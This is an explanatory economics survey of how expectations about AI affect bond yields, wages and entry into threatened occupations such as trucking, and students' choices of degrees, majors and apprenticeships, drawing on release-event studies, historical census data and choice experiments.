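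Shareholders who could borrow freely at 0% would bid the rate up. So the example works only if something stops them, such as lenders who won't accept future AI profits as security, or profits so risky that nobody wants to borrow against them.

Björkegren's result fits this explanation best. If a closed model sends profits to a few firms and an open one spreads the gains, yields should fall after a closed release and rise, or fall less, after an open one. Share prices are less helpful. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved little around model releases. If shareholders were getting richer, share prices should have risen, but a higher equity premium lowers them, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

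In a related argument, the economist Ricardo Caballero has AI gains going to wealthy people who save much of them, which also lowers rates.

**Safer government debt.** In an April 2026 post, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Stanford finance professor Hanno Lustig and his coauthors Kung and Paron offer a more optimistic explanation. The value of Treasuries depends on the government's ability to pay, which growth improves a great deal. By the US budget office's rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on programs such as Medicare and Social Security. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so bondholders gain from it.

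They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would make the national debt worth $1.3 trillion more to investors, and would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points if bond prices fully reflected it (the post also gives this figure as 101). The calculation allows for the higher real interest rates that growth brings. Using the 70-point figure, a 10-basis-point fall in yields implies about 0.014 percentage points of extra yearly growth, or 0.4 points if 30 releases each had this effect. The same fall in yields therefore implies a modest boom under this explanation, but a collapse in growth under the first.

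The calculation depends heavily on the distant future. The budget office expects deficits for the next 30 years, so all of the debt's $32 trillion value in this calculation comes from surpluses after 2055. Congress could also give the gains away, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Andrews and Farboodi raise a different objection. If Treasuries had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around AI releases, and they found no clear pattern of such falls. But *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) shows that this insurance is a poor test. When investors learn of larger deficits, Treasury yields rise but the price of default insurance doesn't systematically change. Investors mostly fear that inflation will erode their money, and default insurance doesn't cover that.

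If investors mainly worry about inflation, good news about the government's finances should lower yields on ordinary Treasuries much more than yields on inflation-protected ones. Around the 17 releases that moved AI forecasts earlier, both fell, and at short maturities the inflation-protected yields fell more. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell, although AI may have made those companies safer. These results are difficult to explain if the main news was about the government's finances.

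### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts will happen after good news about AI. The predictions are the same for Treasury yields but differ for almost everything else. "Other safe debt" means bonds that carry little risk from US public finances, such as those of a foreign government with low debt.

| Explanation | Forecasts of total growth | Wage earners' expected spending | Yields on other safe debt |
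|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Down | Down | Down |
| Fewer extreme outcomes | Down if abundance is less likely | Little change | Down |
| Gains go to shareholders | Up | Down | Down |
| Safer US debt | Up | Up | Little change or up |

Yields on other safe debt are the easiest to check because prices are available every day. If Swiss yields, adjusted for currency risk, fell as much as American ones, the US budget could not be the main reason for the fall. The test isn't perfect, because faster growth would also help other governments pay their debts.

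Surveys would have to supply the other two columns. Researchers could ask the same bond investors about growth, extinction and their own finances before and after a major release. An information experiment would give clearer evidence. It would show some investors a forecast that general AI will arrive earlier than they thought and others a forecast that it will arrive later, then ask all of them how much they want to hold in Treasuries and why. If those who saw the earlier date expected faster growth overall but lower spending by people without shares, that would support Maresca's explanation.

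Records of who buys bonds could also help, since prices alone can't show where the demand comes from. Maresca's mechanism requires demand from people who depend on wages, either directly or through their pension funds, whereas Caballero's requires demand from the rich.

Both release studies stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, so the many models that labs released in 2026 could be used to test their findings on new data. Andrews and Farboodi could apply their method to these dates with the windows and the forecast question already chosen. If the pattern is real, yields should again fall most when forecasts move earlier. If Björkegren is right, yields should also rise when a strong open-weight model comes out. The most informative case would be an open-weight release by a lab that had previously kept its models closed, because the licence would change while the developer stayed the same.

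## Who enters and who leaves an occupation that is expected to disappear

Workers can't sell their training the way investors who change their minds about AI can sell a bond. Someone who doubts that truck driving or contract translation will last may therefore want extra pay before she spends years learning to do it. An obsolescence rent is the extra pay needed to draw workers into an occupation they expect to disappear.

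*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models an occupation that is expected to disappear and compares the model with three groups of US workers: the men who drove horse-drawn wagons before motor trucks, people in occupations at risk from computers, and today's truck drivers.

### Why pay rises before the machine arrives

In the model, each person works for two periods, roughly the two halves of a career. Workers choose an occupation when young and, in the simplest version, can't leave it. A new generation enters every period, so young and old always work side by side. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model. Young and old do the job equally well, and the more workers an occupation has, the less each one earns.

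The occupation goes through three stages. At first, everyone expects demand for workers to stay the same. In the second stage, which Cavounidis and colleagues call "anticipatory dread", people learn that a machine is coming but not when. In each period, the machine has the same chance of arriving and making demand collapse. In the third stage, the aftermath, the machine has arrived and demand is permanently lower.

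Suppose a young worker enters only if she expects to earn at least 200 over the two periods, because she could earn 100 in each period elsewhere. Without a threat, a wage of 100 is enough. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the machine arrives before the second period and cuts her wage to 40. If w is the wage while the machine stays away, and she doesn't discount the future, she needs

w + 0.8w + 0.2 × 40 = 200

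so w has to be about 106.7. The obsolescence rent is the extra 6.7. She ends up with 213.3 if the machine doesn't come and 146.7 if it does, which averages 200, so the rent only makes up for the risk. With a 50% chance of collapse, the wage would have to be 120.

Employers' demand for workers hasn't changed at this stage, but they hire fewer people at a wage of 106.7 than at 100. If they hire about 1% fewer for each 1% rise in pay, employment falls by about 6%. In the full model, workers also differ in how much they dislike the job. Those who still enter mind it least and need less extra pay, so wages and employment change by less than in the example.

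When the machine arrives, pay at first falls below its long-run level because older workers who can't leave compete for the remaining jobs. It partly recovers as fewer young people enter. A researcher who compares pay and employment just before the machine's arrival with their levels long afterward will overstate the damage to pay, because the earlier figure includes the rent, and understate the damage to employment, because some people had already stayed away from the occupation.

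Two assumptions keep the rent in the example small. The first is that workers care only about average earnings. If the worker instead spends what she earns in each period and values money as the worker in the earlier saving example did, she needs 110.7. The second is that the threat is small. If each period lasts 20 years, a 20% chance per period is about 1.1% a year, far below what many people now fear from AI.

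### Why the workforce gets older

In a second version of the model, each worker has some chance, π, of being able to change occupation at the start of the second period, after seeing whether the machine has arrived. An older worker who can move cares only about today's wage, because she will have retired before the next period. A young worker also has to think about the second period, when she may be unable to leave. Without discounting, she enters if the pay she requires per period is no more than

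(w + (1 − π)w′) / (1 + (1 − π))

where w′ is the wage she expects in the second period. In the example, w is 106.7 and w′ is 0.8 × 106.7 + 0.2 × 40, or 93.3. If she can never change occupation, she enters only if she requires 100 or less. If she has a 50% chance of being able to change, she enters if she requires up to 102.2, assuming wages stay as they are. An older worker who requires 103 would therefore take the job, but a young worker who requires 103 would not.

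If everyone could change occupation freely, young and old would make the same choices, and nobody would need extra pay, or a rent, to work in the threatened occupation. When only some can move, the occupation has more old workers than young ones. If mobility is high but not complete, it can have more older workers than it did before the threat was known. Kevin Lang, one of the economists behind the model, gave WGBH (2024) the example of an older worker in a lower-paying job who sees that truck drivers earn well and thinks, "Maybe that's actually a good thing for me to get into."

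An occupation can also age because it is already shrinking. Firms stop hiring young people, and older workers stay because their skills are worth less elsewhere. This does not explain why older outsiders would move in, so entry by older workers is the model's most distinctive prediction.

### Horse-team drivers before the motor truck

Teamsters hauled goods through American cities with horses and wagons. In 1910 only about 10,000 trucks were registered in the US, and it wasn't yet clear whether trucks would run on gasoline or electricity. The First World War showed how useful they were, and by 1920 there were more than a million. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore treat about 1910 to 1919 as the period of dread. A search of Scientific American for articles on motor trucks supports this timing, with 11 results for 1901–1910 and 96 for the next decade. The chance of the truck's arrival rose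 quickly through the decade, whereas the model assumes it is constant.

By one count, the number of teamsters fell from 421,983 in 1910 to 350,657 in 1920, then halved to 177,815 by 1930. The fall in the 1910s is weak evidence that workers left or avoided the job because they expected trucks to replace them. An official count that leaves out store deliverymen fell only from 443,735 to 419,450 over that decade. Teamsters' share of employed men fell by a little over a fifth, but it had also fallen by about a fifth in the decade before, when there were hardly any trucks.

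Cavounidis and colleagues linked individual men's records between censuses to measure how often men in other jobs became teamsters. Men who were 30 in 1920 had become teamsters over the previous decade at about 66% of the rate for men who were 30 in 1910, while the oldest men had done so at a higher rate than before. Young teamsters also became less likely to stay in the job, and the oldest became more likely to. Among general laborers, the group that exchanged the most workers with teamsters, the changes in entry and staying differed much less by age.

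Young men may also have avoided horses because they preferred to drive trucks. Among the teamsters who left in the 1910s, 5.3% of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 2.1% of those aged 56 to 65. But these shares are small, so the attraction of trucks explains only a little of the change.

The wage data are the thinnest, because they come from union pay scales in five cities and start in 1913, too late to show what happened to pay when the threat first appeared. Teamsters' pay relative to similar trades, such as carpenters and painters, was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913–1916, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8% in a single year. The rise began in 1917, when the US entered the war, so the army's need for hauling could have caused it. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that railroad freight was flat from 1916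 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, but railroad tonnage is a poor measure of demand for wagons within cities.

An earlier version of the study, by Cavounidis and colleagues in 2023, also covered dressmakers and hatmakers, whose work moved to factories as department stores began to sell ready-made clothes. *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that the proportion of young women in these trades fell between 1900 and 1910, before employment halved in the next decade. There are no wage data for these trades, so they can't be used to test whether workers received a rent.

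### Occupations at risk from computers

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. Cavounidis and colleagues compared these estimates with US survey data on 301 large occupations from 2005 to 2019. To exclude occupations that computers had already severely affected, they also separately analyzed 152 that had grown until 2013 and lost no more than 18% of their jobs afterward.

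The table compares an occupation that Frey and Osborne rated 100% likely to be computerized with one they rated 0%.

| Occupations and period | Employment growth per year | Earnings growth per year | Extra aging per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 301, 2005–2019 | 3.5% slower | 0.37% faster | 0.064 years |
| The 152, 2005–2019 | 2.0% slower | 0.22% faster | 0.055 years |
| All 301, 2013–2019 | 3.2% slower | 1.1% faster | 0.095 years |
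| The 152, 2013–2019 | 2.0% slower | 0.66% faster | 0.087 years |

All three measures move in the direction the model predicts, but the effects on pay and age are small. Over 14 years, average age rose by about nine months more in the riskiest of the 152 occupations than in the safest, and earnings rose by about 3% more. Part of the earnings difference comes from who works in these occupations. When the researchers adjusted for age, education and other personal characteristics, the earnings effect for 2005–2019 fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The effect for 2013–2019 barely changed.

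Cavounidis and colleagues argue that if computers had already reduced demand for these workers, earnings should have fallen, so the rise in earnings must come from workers' reluctance to enter. But automation can also raise pay directly. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports research finding that automating the tasks that need little expertise raises wages and reduces employment. If software takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. Beginners often do the simple tasks, so the average age in the occupation would probably rise too. These effects would produce the same signs in all three columns even if no one anticipated automation.

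The ratings also reflect expert estimates rather than workers' beliefs. In a survey by the economist Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues, respondents on average underestimated the automation risk of their own occupation, especially those in highly automatable occupations. People who don't see a risk have no reason to demand higher pay for it. New entrants might judge the risk more accurately than people already in the job, but the survey data on earnings and age can't show whether they do.

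### Truck drivers and self-driving cars

Truck drivers are a cleaner case because machines have not yet replaced many of them. Cavounidis and colleagues began their research with truckers but found "very mixed" evidence on whether pay is unusually high and employment unusually low, since the results vary with the data source and comparison group. NBER notes that truckers' relative pay was near its peak in mid-2022, but that it was too soon to separate the effects of automation fears from those of the pandemic.

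Cavounidis and colleagues compared men's entry into truck driving in 2015–18 with 2005–06, relative to changes in similar occupations that were safer from automation, such as cooks and construction managers. Relative entry fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among most older men. Drivers aged 46 to 56 also became more likely to stay. But among men aged 30 and under, entry fell about as much as in the safer occupations, although the model predicts that the youngest should react most.

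*End of the Road* (Salman, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It treats Waymo's launch of robotaxis in Phoenix and San Francisco as news about self-driving technology. Because Waymo chose where to run its cars, and those neighborhoods may have been changing for other reasons, the main test looks at New York State, which had no robotaxis. It uses data on Facebook friendships to identify the New York zip codes with the most ties to the places where Waymo was operating.

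After robotaxis appeared, heavy-truck licenses fell as a share of new driver's licenses in New York zip codes with more ties to places with robotaxis, relative to other zip codes in the same county. For each additional standard deviation of ties, the share was 0.23 percentage points lower, or 9% of its average. Among people aged 42 and under, it was 0.41 points lower. Salman found no such drop for bus and local delivery drivers, whose work is harder to automate, or in zip codes with more ties to similar places without robotaxis.

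Extrapolating from New York licenses, Salman estimates that a similar increase in ties nationwide would mean about 180,000 fewer drivers. The estimated effect is much smaller in Salman's national survey data, a 1.2% fall in the share of the labor force that drives for a living. That would be about 24,000 of the 2 million heavy truck drivers in the US. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because the survey data end in 2021 and include other kinds of drivers. In the survey data, drivers in places with more ties also earned about 2.6% more and worked slightly longer hours. Part of the extra earnings is pay for the extra hours, but the rest could be an obsolescence rent.

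Households with more ties also raised their spending on alcohol and tobacco by $2.60 a month, or 15%. Salman takes this as a sign of anxiety about automation, though the survey groups drivers with factory and other transportation workers.

Other factors could make young people avoid trucking. American Compass' *The modern economy needs truckers more than ever* describes high driver turnover since deregulation in 1980, partly because companies sold drivers trucks through lease-to-own deals that often left them worse off than employees. Chan's (2026) newsletter *Artificial Intelligence versus Immigration* puts the loss of drivers from new federal transportation rules at 200,000. These factors could explain a national shortage of drivers in 2026, but they would not easily explain why licenses fell most in places whose residents have friends in Phoenix and San Francisco.

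Surveys of current drivers can't show how the threat of automation affects who enters and leaves the occupation, because people who took the threat seriously may have left or never started. The drivers who remain are likely to be those who think the risk is low.

### How much pay people say they would give up

An experiment can measure how much people in general, not just those already in an occupation, value a lower risk of automation. In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) surveyed 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60 in the fall of 2023. Respondents imagined having a 40-year-old son or daughter and made seven choices between two careers for this child. The careers differed in pay, education, seniority and automation risk, which was 30%, 45% or 60%. The survey defined this risk as the probability that robots or AI could completely replace the occupation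 within ten years.

Choices like these show how much pay people would give up for a safer job. If people are equally split between a safer job and a riskier one that pays CHF 16,000 more (a Swiss franc was worth about $1.10), the extra safety is worth about CHF 16,000 to them. In the simplest statistical model, lowering the risk by ten percentage points had as much effect on choices as raising pay by CHF 16,368 a year, or 19% of the median wage. When Cattaneo and colleagues allowed tastes to differ between people, the figure was CHF 15,333, or 17%. Going from an ordinary job to top management was worth only about CHF 1,300 to 1,500.

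People paid more for safety when the risk was already high. In later slides, Cattaneo and colleagues report that people valued each ten-point cut in risk at CHF 11,474 when the risk was between 30% and 45%, and at CHF 18,421 when it was between 45% and 60%. Women, people over 50 and people without a degree also valued safety more, but the differences between groups were small.

These amounts are hard to explain as a response to expected losses alone. Suppose the child earns the median wage of CHF 88,000 and would retire at 65. In the worst case, machines replace the occupation after five years and the child never earns anything again. That would cost 20 years of pay, or CHF 1.76 million, so lowering the risk by ten percentage points is worth CHF 176,000 on average. Giving up CHF 16,368 a year for the 25 years until retirement costs about CHF 409,000. A strong fear of ruin could explain part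 of the difference, but most people who lose an occupation find other work.

The experiment more likely overstates what people would really give up. Nobody lost any pay by choosing the safer career. The money was also the child's, and parents may be more cautious for a child than for themselves. The risk appeared as a precise number next to only three other features, whereas real job advertisements don't include it. Some respondents may also have read a 60% chance that technology *could* replace the occupation as a 60% chance that their child would be out of work.

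Cattaneo and colleagues argue that their method reduces this bias because it doesn't ask people directly to put a price on safety, and because most people have thought about careers before. They also cite a study of call-center workers whose answers in a choice experiment closely matched the jobs they took in a field experiment. But call-center workers know from experience what working conditions are like, while few people have experienced a 45% chance that their occupation will disappear.

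The Swiss figure is also far larger than any premium in the US data. Earnings in the riskiest of the 152 occupations rose about 3% relative to the safest over 14 years, for a 100-point difference in rated risk. The Swiss answers could still be right, because an employer has to pay only enough to attract the last worker it needs, who may hardly worry about automation.

### What rising pay can mean

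Pay in an occupation can rise because people expect the occupation to disappear and fewer of them enter it. A student could mistake this obsolescence rent for a sign that the occupation has a good future. The student can't tell the difference from pay alone, but data on employment and the age of new entrants can help.

| What is happening | Pay | Employment | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is growing | Up | Up | Often young |
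| People fear a future collapse | Up | Down | Older |
| Machines take over the simple tasks | Up | Down | More experienced |
| Working conditions are getting worse | Up | Down | Those who mind least |
| Demand is already falling | Down | Down | Few |

The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, but the previous jobs of older entrants offer one clue. If machines have made the work harder, new entrants should already have related skills. If fear is keeping young people away, older workers from unrelated jobs should also enter.

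There is not yet clear evidence of a rent for generative AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that US wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in occupations with higher AI exposure, the opposite of what a rent would produce. But the study compares only 22 broad occupational groups, and wages in the more exposed groups were already growing more slowly before 2019. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites research on job postings in 39 countries that found pay rose slightly after ChatGPT's release for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI. That fits the expertise explanation better than the fear explanation. Employers may also use the threat of automation to hold pay down, which would hide a rent.

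Salman suggests that young people's own choices may explain part of the fall in their employment in AI-exposed occupations. Falling enrollment in computer science may be one sign of such choices. But Raymond and Dillon found that firms cut junior hiring after they adopted Copilot, so at least part of the fall comes from employers.

A rent also requires a safer alternative. In the example, the worker needed 200 because she could earn that much elsewhere. If every other occupation also had a 20% chance of its wage falling to 40, she could expect only 100 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 188 elsewhere, and a wage of 100 would again be enough. So if people expect AI to take over most work at about the same time, no occupation has to pay extra, however much they fear it. Rents should be largest when people expect AI to replace some occupations, such as translators, but not others, such as nurses.

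### How a shortage can bring the machine sooner

Fear of automation can also help cause it. Suppose a machine that can do the job costs a firm 105 per worker replaced in each period. The firm keeps its workers at a wage of 100, but buys the machine if young workers push the wage up to 106.7 by staying away. Their 20% estimate of the chance of automation was then too low. Those who foresee this will ask for even more pay, which gives firms a stronger reason to automate.

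Salman proposes this loop for truck driving but doesn't test whether firms automate sooner where drivers are scarce. A writer in The American Conservative describes a version that starts with falling pay, which leads fewer young people to become truckers, and the shortage then becomes an argument for self-driving trucks. In both versions, a shortage matters most once self-driving trucks nearly work. A 7% rise in drivers' pay won't put the trucks on the road before they can do the job, though it does mean a bigger potential market for the companies developing them.

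Falling wages can slow automation once it is under way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, so firms save less by automating further. If the wage in the example falls to 40, a machine that costs 105 no longer pays for itself, and firms will replace the remaining workers only when the machine's price falls below 40. Fear can therefore bring the first machines sooner, while the remaining workers keep their jobs longer by accepting much lower pay.

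## How students and workers change their education and training

A young person who stays out of trucking because she expects self-driving trucks still has to decide what to train for instead. Training takes time and money now and brings higher pay later, so she needs some idea of how long the higher pay will last.

### What a degree is worth if it pays off for ten years

Suppose a degree costs a student $200,000 by the day she graduates, made up of $60,000 in fees and $140,000 in pay she gives up while studying. Afterward it raises her pay by $25,000 a year for T years. At an interest rate of 3%, the degree's value to her at graduation, after subtracting its cost, is

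25,000 × (1 − 1.03^(−T)) / 0.03 − 200,000

| Years of higher pay (T) | Value of the extra pay | Value after subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $490,000 | $290,000 |
| 20 | $372,000 | $172,000 |
| 10 | $213,000 | $13,000 |
| 5 | $114,000 | −$86,000 |

If a student expects AI to end the extra pay from a degree after 10 years instead of 30, that extra pay loses a little over half its value. Her net gain falls by 95%, because the degree still costs the same.

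Shorter courses look better when students expect the gain in pay to last fewer years. A one-year certificate that costs $50,000 and raises pay by $8,000 a year is worth $107,000 if the raise lasts 30 years, far less than the degree. If both raises last only ten years, the certificate is worth $18,000 and the degree $13,000. In spring 2026, enrollment in undergraduate certificate programs grew by 10.2%, faster than in associate or bachelor's programs, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), which draws on records from nearly all US colleges. Many of these students may want a cheaper course for reasons unrelated to AI.

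The $25,000 is the difference between her pay with a degree and without one, so the degree's value also depends on what AI does to jobs that don't need a degree. If AI lowers pay by the same amount with or without a degree, the degree is worth as much as before. If AI leaves fewer jobs for 18-year-olds, she gives up less by studying. If she could earn only half as much during those years, the degree would cost $130,000, and it would be worth $83,000 even if it paid off for only ten years.

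Uncertainty about how long a degree will raise pay is a reason to choose general skills. Suppose a student thinks a specialized degree will add $25,000 a year to her pay and that the gain is equally likely to last 10 years or 30, so the degree is worth $152,000 on average. A broader degree that costs the same but adds only $18,000 a year, for 30 years whatever AI does, is worth $153,000. If she dislikes risk, she should choose the broader one. This assumes general skills keep their value, but AI that can do most office work might end the $18,000 gain as well.

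A student might also wait before enrolling. Suppose the extra $25,000 a year from a degree is equally likely to last 30 years or only five, and she will learn which within a year. If she enrolls now, the degree is worth $102,000 on average, including an $86,000 loss in the bad case. If she waits and enrolls only after good news, her plan is worth about $136,000, even though starting late costs her a year of extra pay. If the extra pay lasted ten years in the bad case, she should enroll now, because the degree would pay for itself either way. Waiting for news about AI is worthwhile only if the news comes soon, and a student who wants to be certain could wait for decades.

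### How uncertainty drives students out of exposed fields

Palazzo works out what happens when all students weigh uncertainty about AI. In the model, people train when young and work when old. They choose among 14 paths, which range from law and engineering to manual trades and no training at all. AI will change pay in each path by an amount that nobody knows yet, and pay in a path also falls as more people choose it. A student judges each path by

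expected pay − (ρ/2) × σ²

where pay is in logarithms, σ measures how uncertain AI's effect on pay is, and ρ is how much she dislikes risk. Palazzo sets ρ to 2. If AI's effect on pay in some field has a standard deviation of 30%, σ² is 0.09, and she treats the field as if it paid about 9% less.

With Palazzo's other parameter values, that much uncertainty shrinks a field that employs 2% of all workers by about 5.5%. The shortage raises expected pay by about 1.9%, only a small part of the 9%, so the people who still enter are mostly those who like the work. In the earlier model of a disappearing occupation, workers need higher pay because they expect to earn less later, but in Palazzo's model they need it even if AI is as likely to help the field as to hurt it.

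Students also limit pay gains in promising fields by crowding into them. If AI raises demand for a field of the same size enough that pay would otherwise rise by 10%, more people train for it and pay rises by only about 7.9%.

To apply the model to the US, Palazzo compares the government's ten-year job projections from 2021 with those from 2024 and treats the change as AI's expected effect on demand. Uncertainty is again measured as the gap between what AI could do and what it does now. In the simulation, architecture, the most uncertain field, loses 4% of its workers even though its job projections improved, and up to 7% if students are more worried by uncertainty. Expected pay changes by no more than 6% in any field.

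The size of these effects depends on Palazzo's assumption that students would, on average, give up 10% of their pay to avoid the uncertainty. Palazzo does not measure how uncertain students really are. The gap is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because an occupation where AI already does everything it could do counts as perfectly predictable, even though next year's models may do more. In the simulation, students avoid engineering, but American students have been moving into it.

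### Which majors students are leaving

Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science at US four-year colleges was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a 12.4% drop for fall 2026 and a 6.2% rise in health majors. Only about 46% of institutions had reported fall data, according to Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, so the final figures may differ. Students seem to be changing subjects rather than giving up on college. Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, and Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, calls it remarkably steady.

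In June 2026, Goldman Sachs economists reported that students were moving away from the majors most at risk from AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *College students are voting with their feet on AI*). They estimated the risk for more than 180 majors by averaging the automation risk of the jobs recent graduates had taken. Computer science and statistics were among the riskiest majors, and nursing and pharmacy were among the safest. In the 2025–26 academic year, enrollment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10%, while enrollment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. The economists found no such pattern before 2024–25.

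Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted degrees into five groups by AI exposure, based on the jobs that young graduates held from 2009 to 2019. Enrollment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, even though enrollment in computer science had declined.

Much of this disagreement is about engineering and business. Eckhardt and Goldschlag count engineering as highly exposed because AI could do many of engineers' tasks, but their measure doesn't separate tasks in which AI helps engineers from tasks it takes over. Goldman's measure is meant to capture only the risk of being replaced. Suppose a college has 100 students in computer science, 100 in engineering and 300 in business, and computer science shrinks by 10% while the other two each grow by 3%. Exposed majors gain two students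 if all three count as exposed, but lose ten if only computer science does.

The starting year also matters. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so much of the growth since 2017 can't be a response to it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that degrees more exposed to AI tended to grow more slowly between 2024 and 2025. That result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is in the same direction as Goldman's.

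Neither analysis can separate fear of the future from the effects of a bad job market now. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei notes that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in hiring, partly because they first have to see how older students fare. The fall in computer science enrollment in 2025 could therefore be a late response to the drop in technical hiring that began in 2022, which had other causes besides AI. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes a student in Ohio who had chosen business analytics two years earlier to learn marketable skills. AI can now easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning.

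Some of the decline in computer science enrollment comes from the loss of international students, as federal policies have made student visas harder to get. A researcher at the Clearinghouse told Michigan Public (2026) that programs had lost these students as well as students influenced by AI. The loss of international students probably matters most in graduate programs, where computer science enrollment fell by 14% in fall 2025, compared with 3.6% for undergraduates at four-year colleges, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*. But two-year colleges, which have few international students, lost 11.2% of their computer science enrollment in spring 2026, so American students must be turning away from the field too.

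Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42% of US bachelor's students surveyed in October 2025 had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite the same research as finding that 16% had already changed their field. Gallup didn't ask which way they had moved, so the 16% figure doesn't distinguish students who moved into fields like data science from those who left them.

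Students moving in opposite directions would also explain why other researchers find so little change. In Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, the economist Jacob Light reports, based on catalogs from about 1,000 US universities, that the types of courses students take have hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed 80 high school students and found that generative AI had made 11% more inclined to study computing and 10% less inclined, though a sample that small can reveal only a large effect.

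### Swiss apprenticeship searches after ChatGPT

Swiss teenagers were choosing their occupations when ChatGPT came out, before it could have changed the jobs on offer. After compulsory school, about two-thirds of them start a three- or four-year apprenticeship in one of about 240 occupations. Most firms advertise their apprenticeships on a national website. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) counted searches on this site by occupation, region and day from January 2021 to June 2023. They compared searches before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, adjusting for the season, the year, holidays and each occupation's usual popularity.

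| Occupations | Change in searches after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| All | −8% |
| Mostly manual tasks | −5% |
| Mostly cognitive tasks | −14% |
| Least demanding in the local language | −5% |
| Most demanding in the local language | −15% |
| Least demanding in math | −13% |
| Most demanding in math | −6% |

This is a cleaner test of expectations than US enrollment. Searches were normal in the weeks before the release and fell right after it, but the number of places that firms advertised did not change significantly, so teenagers weren't responding to a shortage of places. They weren't following the expert predictions of the time either. Searches fell by 11% for the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated least likely to be automated and by 7% for those rated most likely, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Teenagers seem to have judged for themselves that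 a chatbot threatens office work more than carpentry.

It is harder to see why a chatbot would make young people search less for manual jobs. Goller and colleagues suggest that young people had become unsure which skills would last, but something else that winter might also have reduced searches of every kind. The gap between the declines for cognitive and manual jobs is therefore better evidence of an anticipation effect than the 8% average decline.

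In the published version, *This time it's different* (2025), Goller and colleagues report that although searches fell, the number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not. They found that the quality of applicants declined, particularly for commercial office jobs, the most common Swiss apprenticeship. In Palazzo's model, a field that people avoid ends up with fewer workers, but Swiss firms may still have filled their places by taking applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

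Teenagers might avoid these occupations because they fear being replaced or because they don't want to work with AI. Fear of being replaced mattered more in an early 2025 experiment with more than 7,000 Swiss teenagers aged about 15 (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner 2026, *Generative AI and Career Choices*). Each chose three times between two training programs that differed in later pay, automation risk, use of generative AI and opportunities for continuing education. On average, they wanted CHF 853 more a month, about 12% of median pay, to accept an automation risk 20 percentage points higher. They wanted only CHF 113 more to use AI for an extra 20% of their tasks, and would have given up CHF 101 a month to do so if it didn't raise the automation risk.

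The teenagers Gschwendt and colleagues studied would also have accepted CHF 639 less a month for an occupation in which employers encourage continuing education, the same amount they would have given up to lower the automation risk by 15 points. Continuing education lets people adjust after they see what AI does, so it partly solves the problem of choosing too early. Adults in Cattaneo and colleagues' experiment wanted extra pay equal to about 34% of median pay for a 20-point increase in risk. Gschwendt and colleagues think teenagers want less because they have more time to adjust and have invested less in any one occupation.

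### The warning about radiologists

Students can also lose out by acting on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. American doctors need about five years after medical school to qualify in radiology, so those who started in 2016 would have finished when the first five years were up. If AI had overtaken radiologists by then, the degree calculation would have given their training a negative value.

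In 2025, US hospitals were still short of radiologists, and training programs were still adding places. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals had also been ordering more scans. In the degree calculation, T runs until employers stop paying extra for the skill, which may be long after AI can do the main task. A medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's forecast may have been nearly right about the technology and still missed a well-paid career.

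Today's warnings could still be right. AI in 2026 can do far more than read images, and a student who starts training now needs her skill to stay valuable into the 2050s or later.

### Adults who consider retraining

Workers who are already in a job have fewer years left to earn back the cost of training. With future pay discounted at 3% a year, a $15,000 course that raises pay by $2,500 a year is worth $49,000 over 30 years, but only $15,600 to a worker who retires in seven years, barely more than it costs. A 35-year-old who expects AI to make the new skill worthless in seven years faces the same return. Fear of AI can therefore make workers want to leave their occupation and doubt that any course is worth the money.

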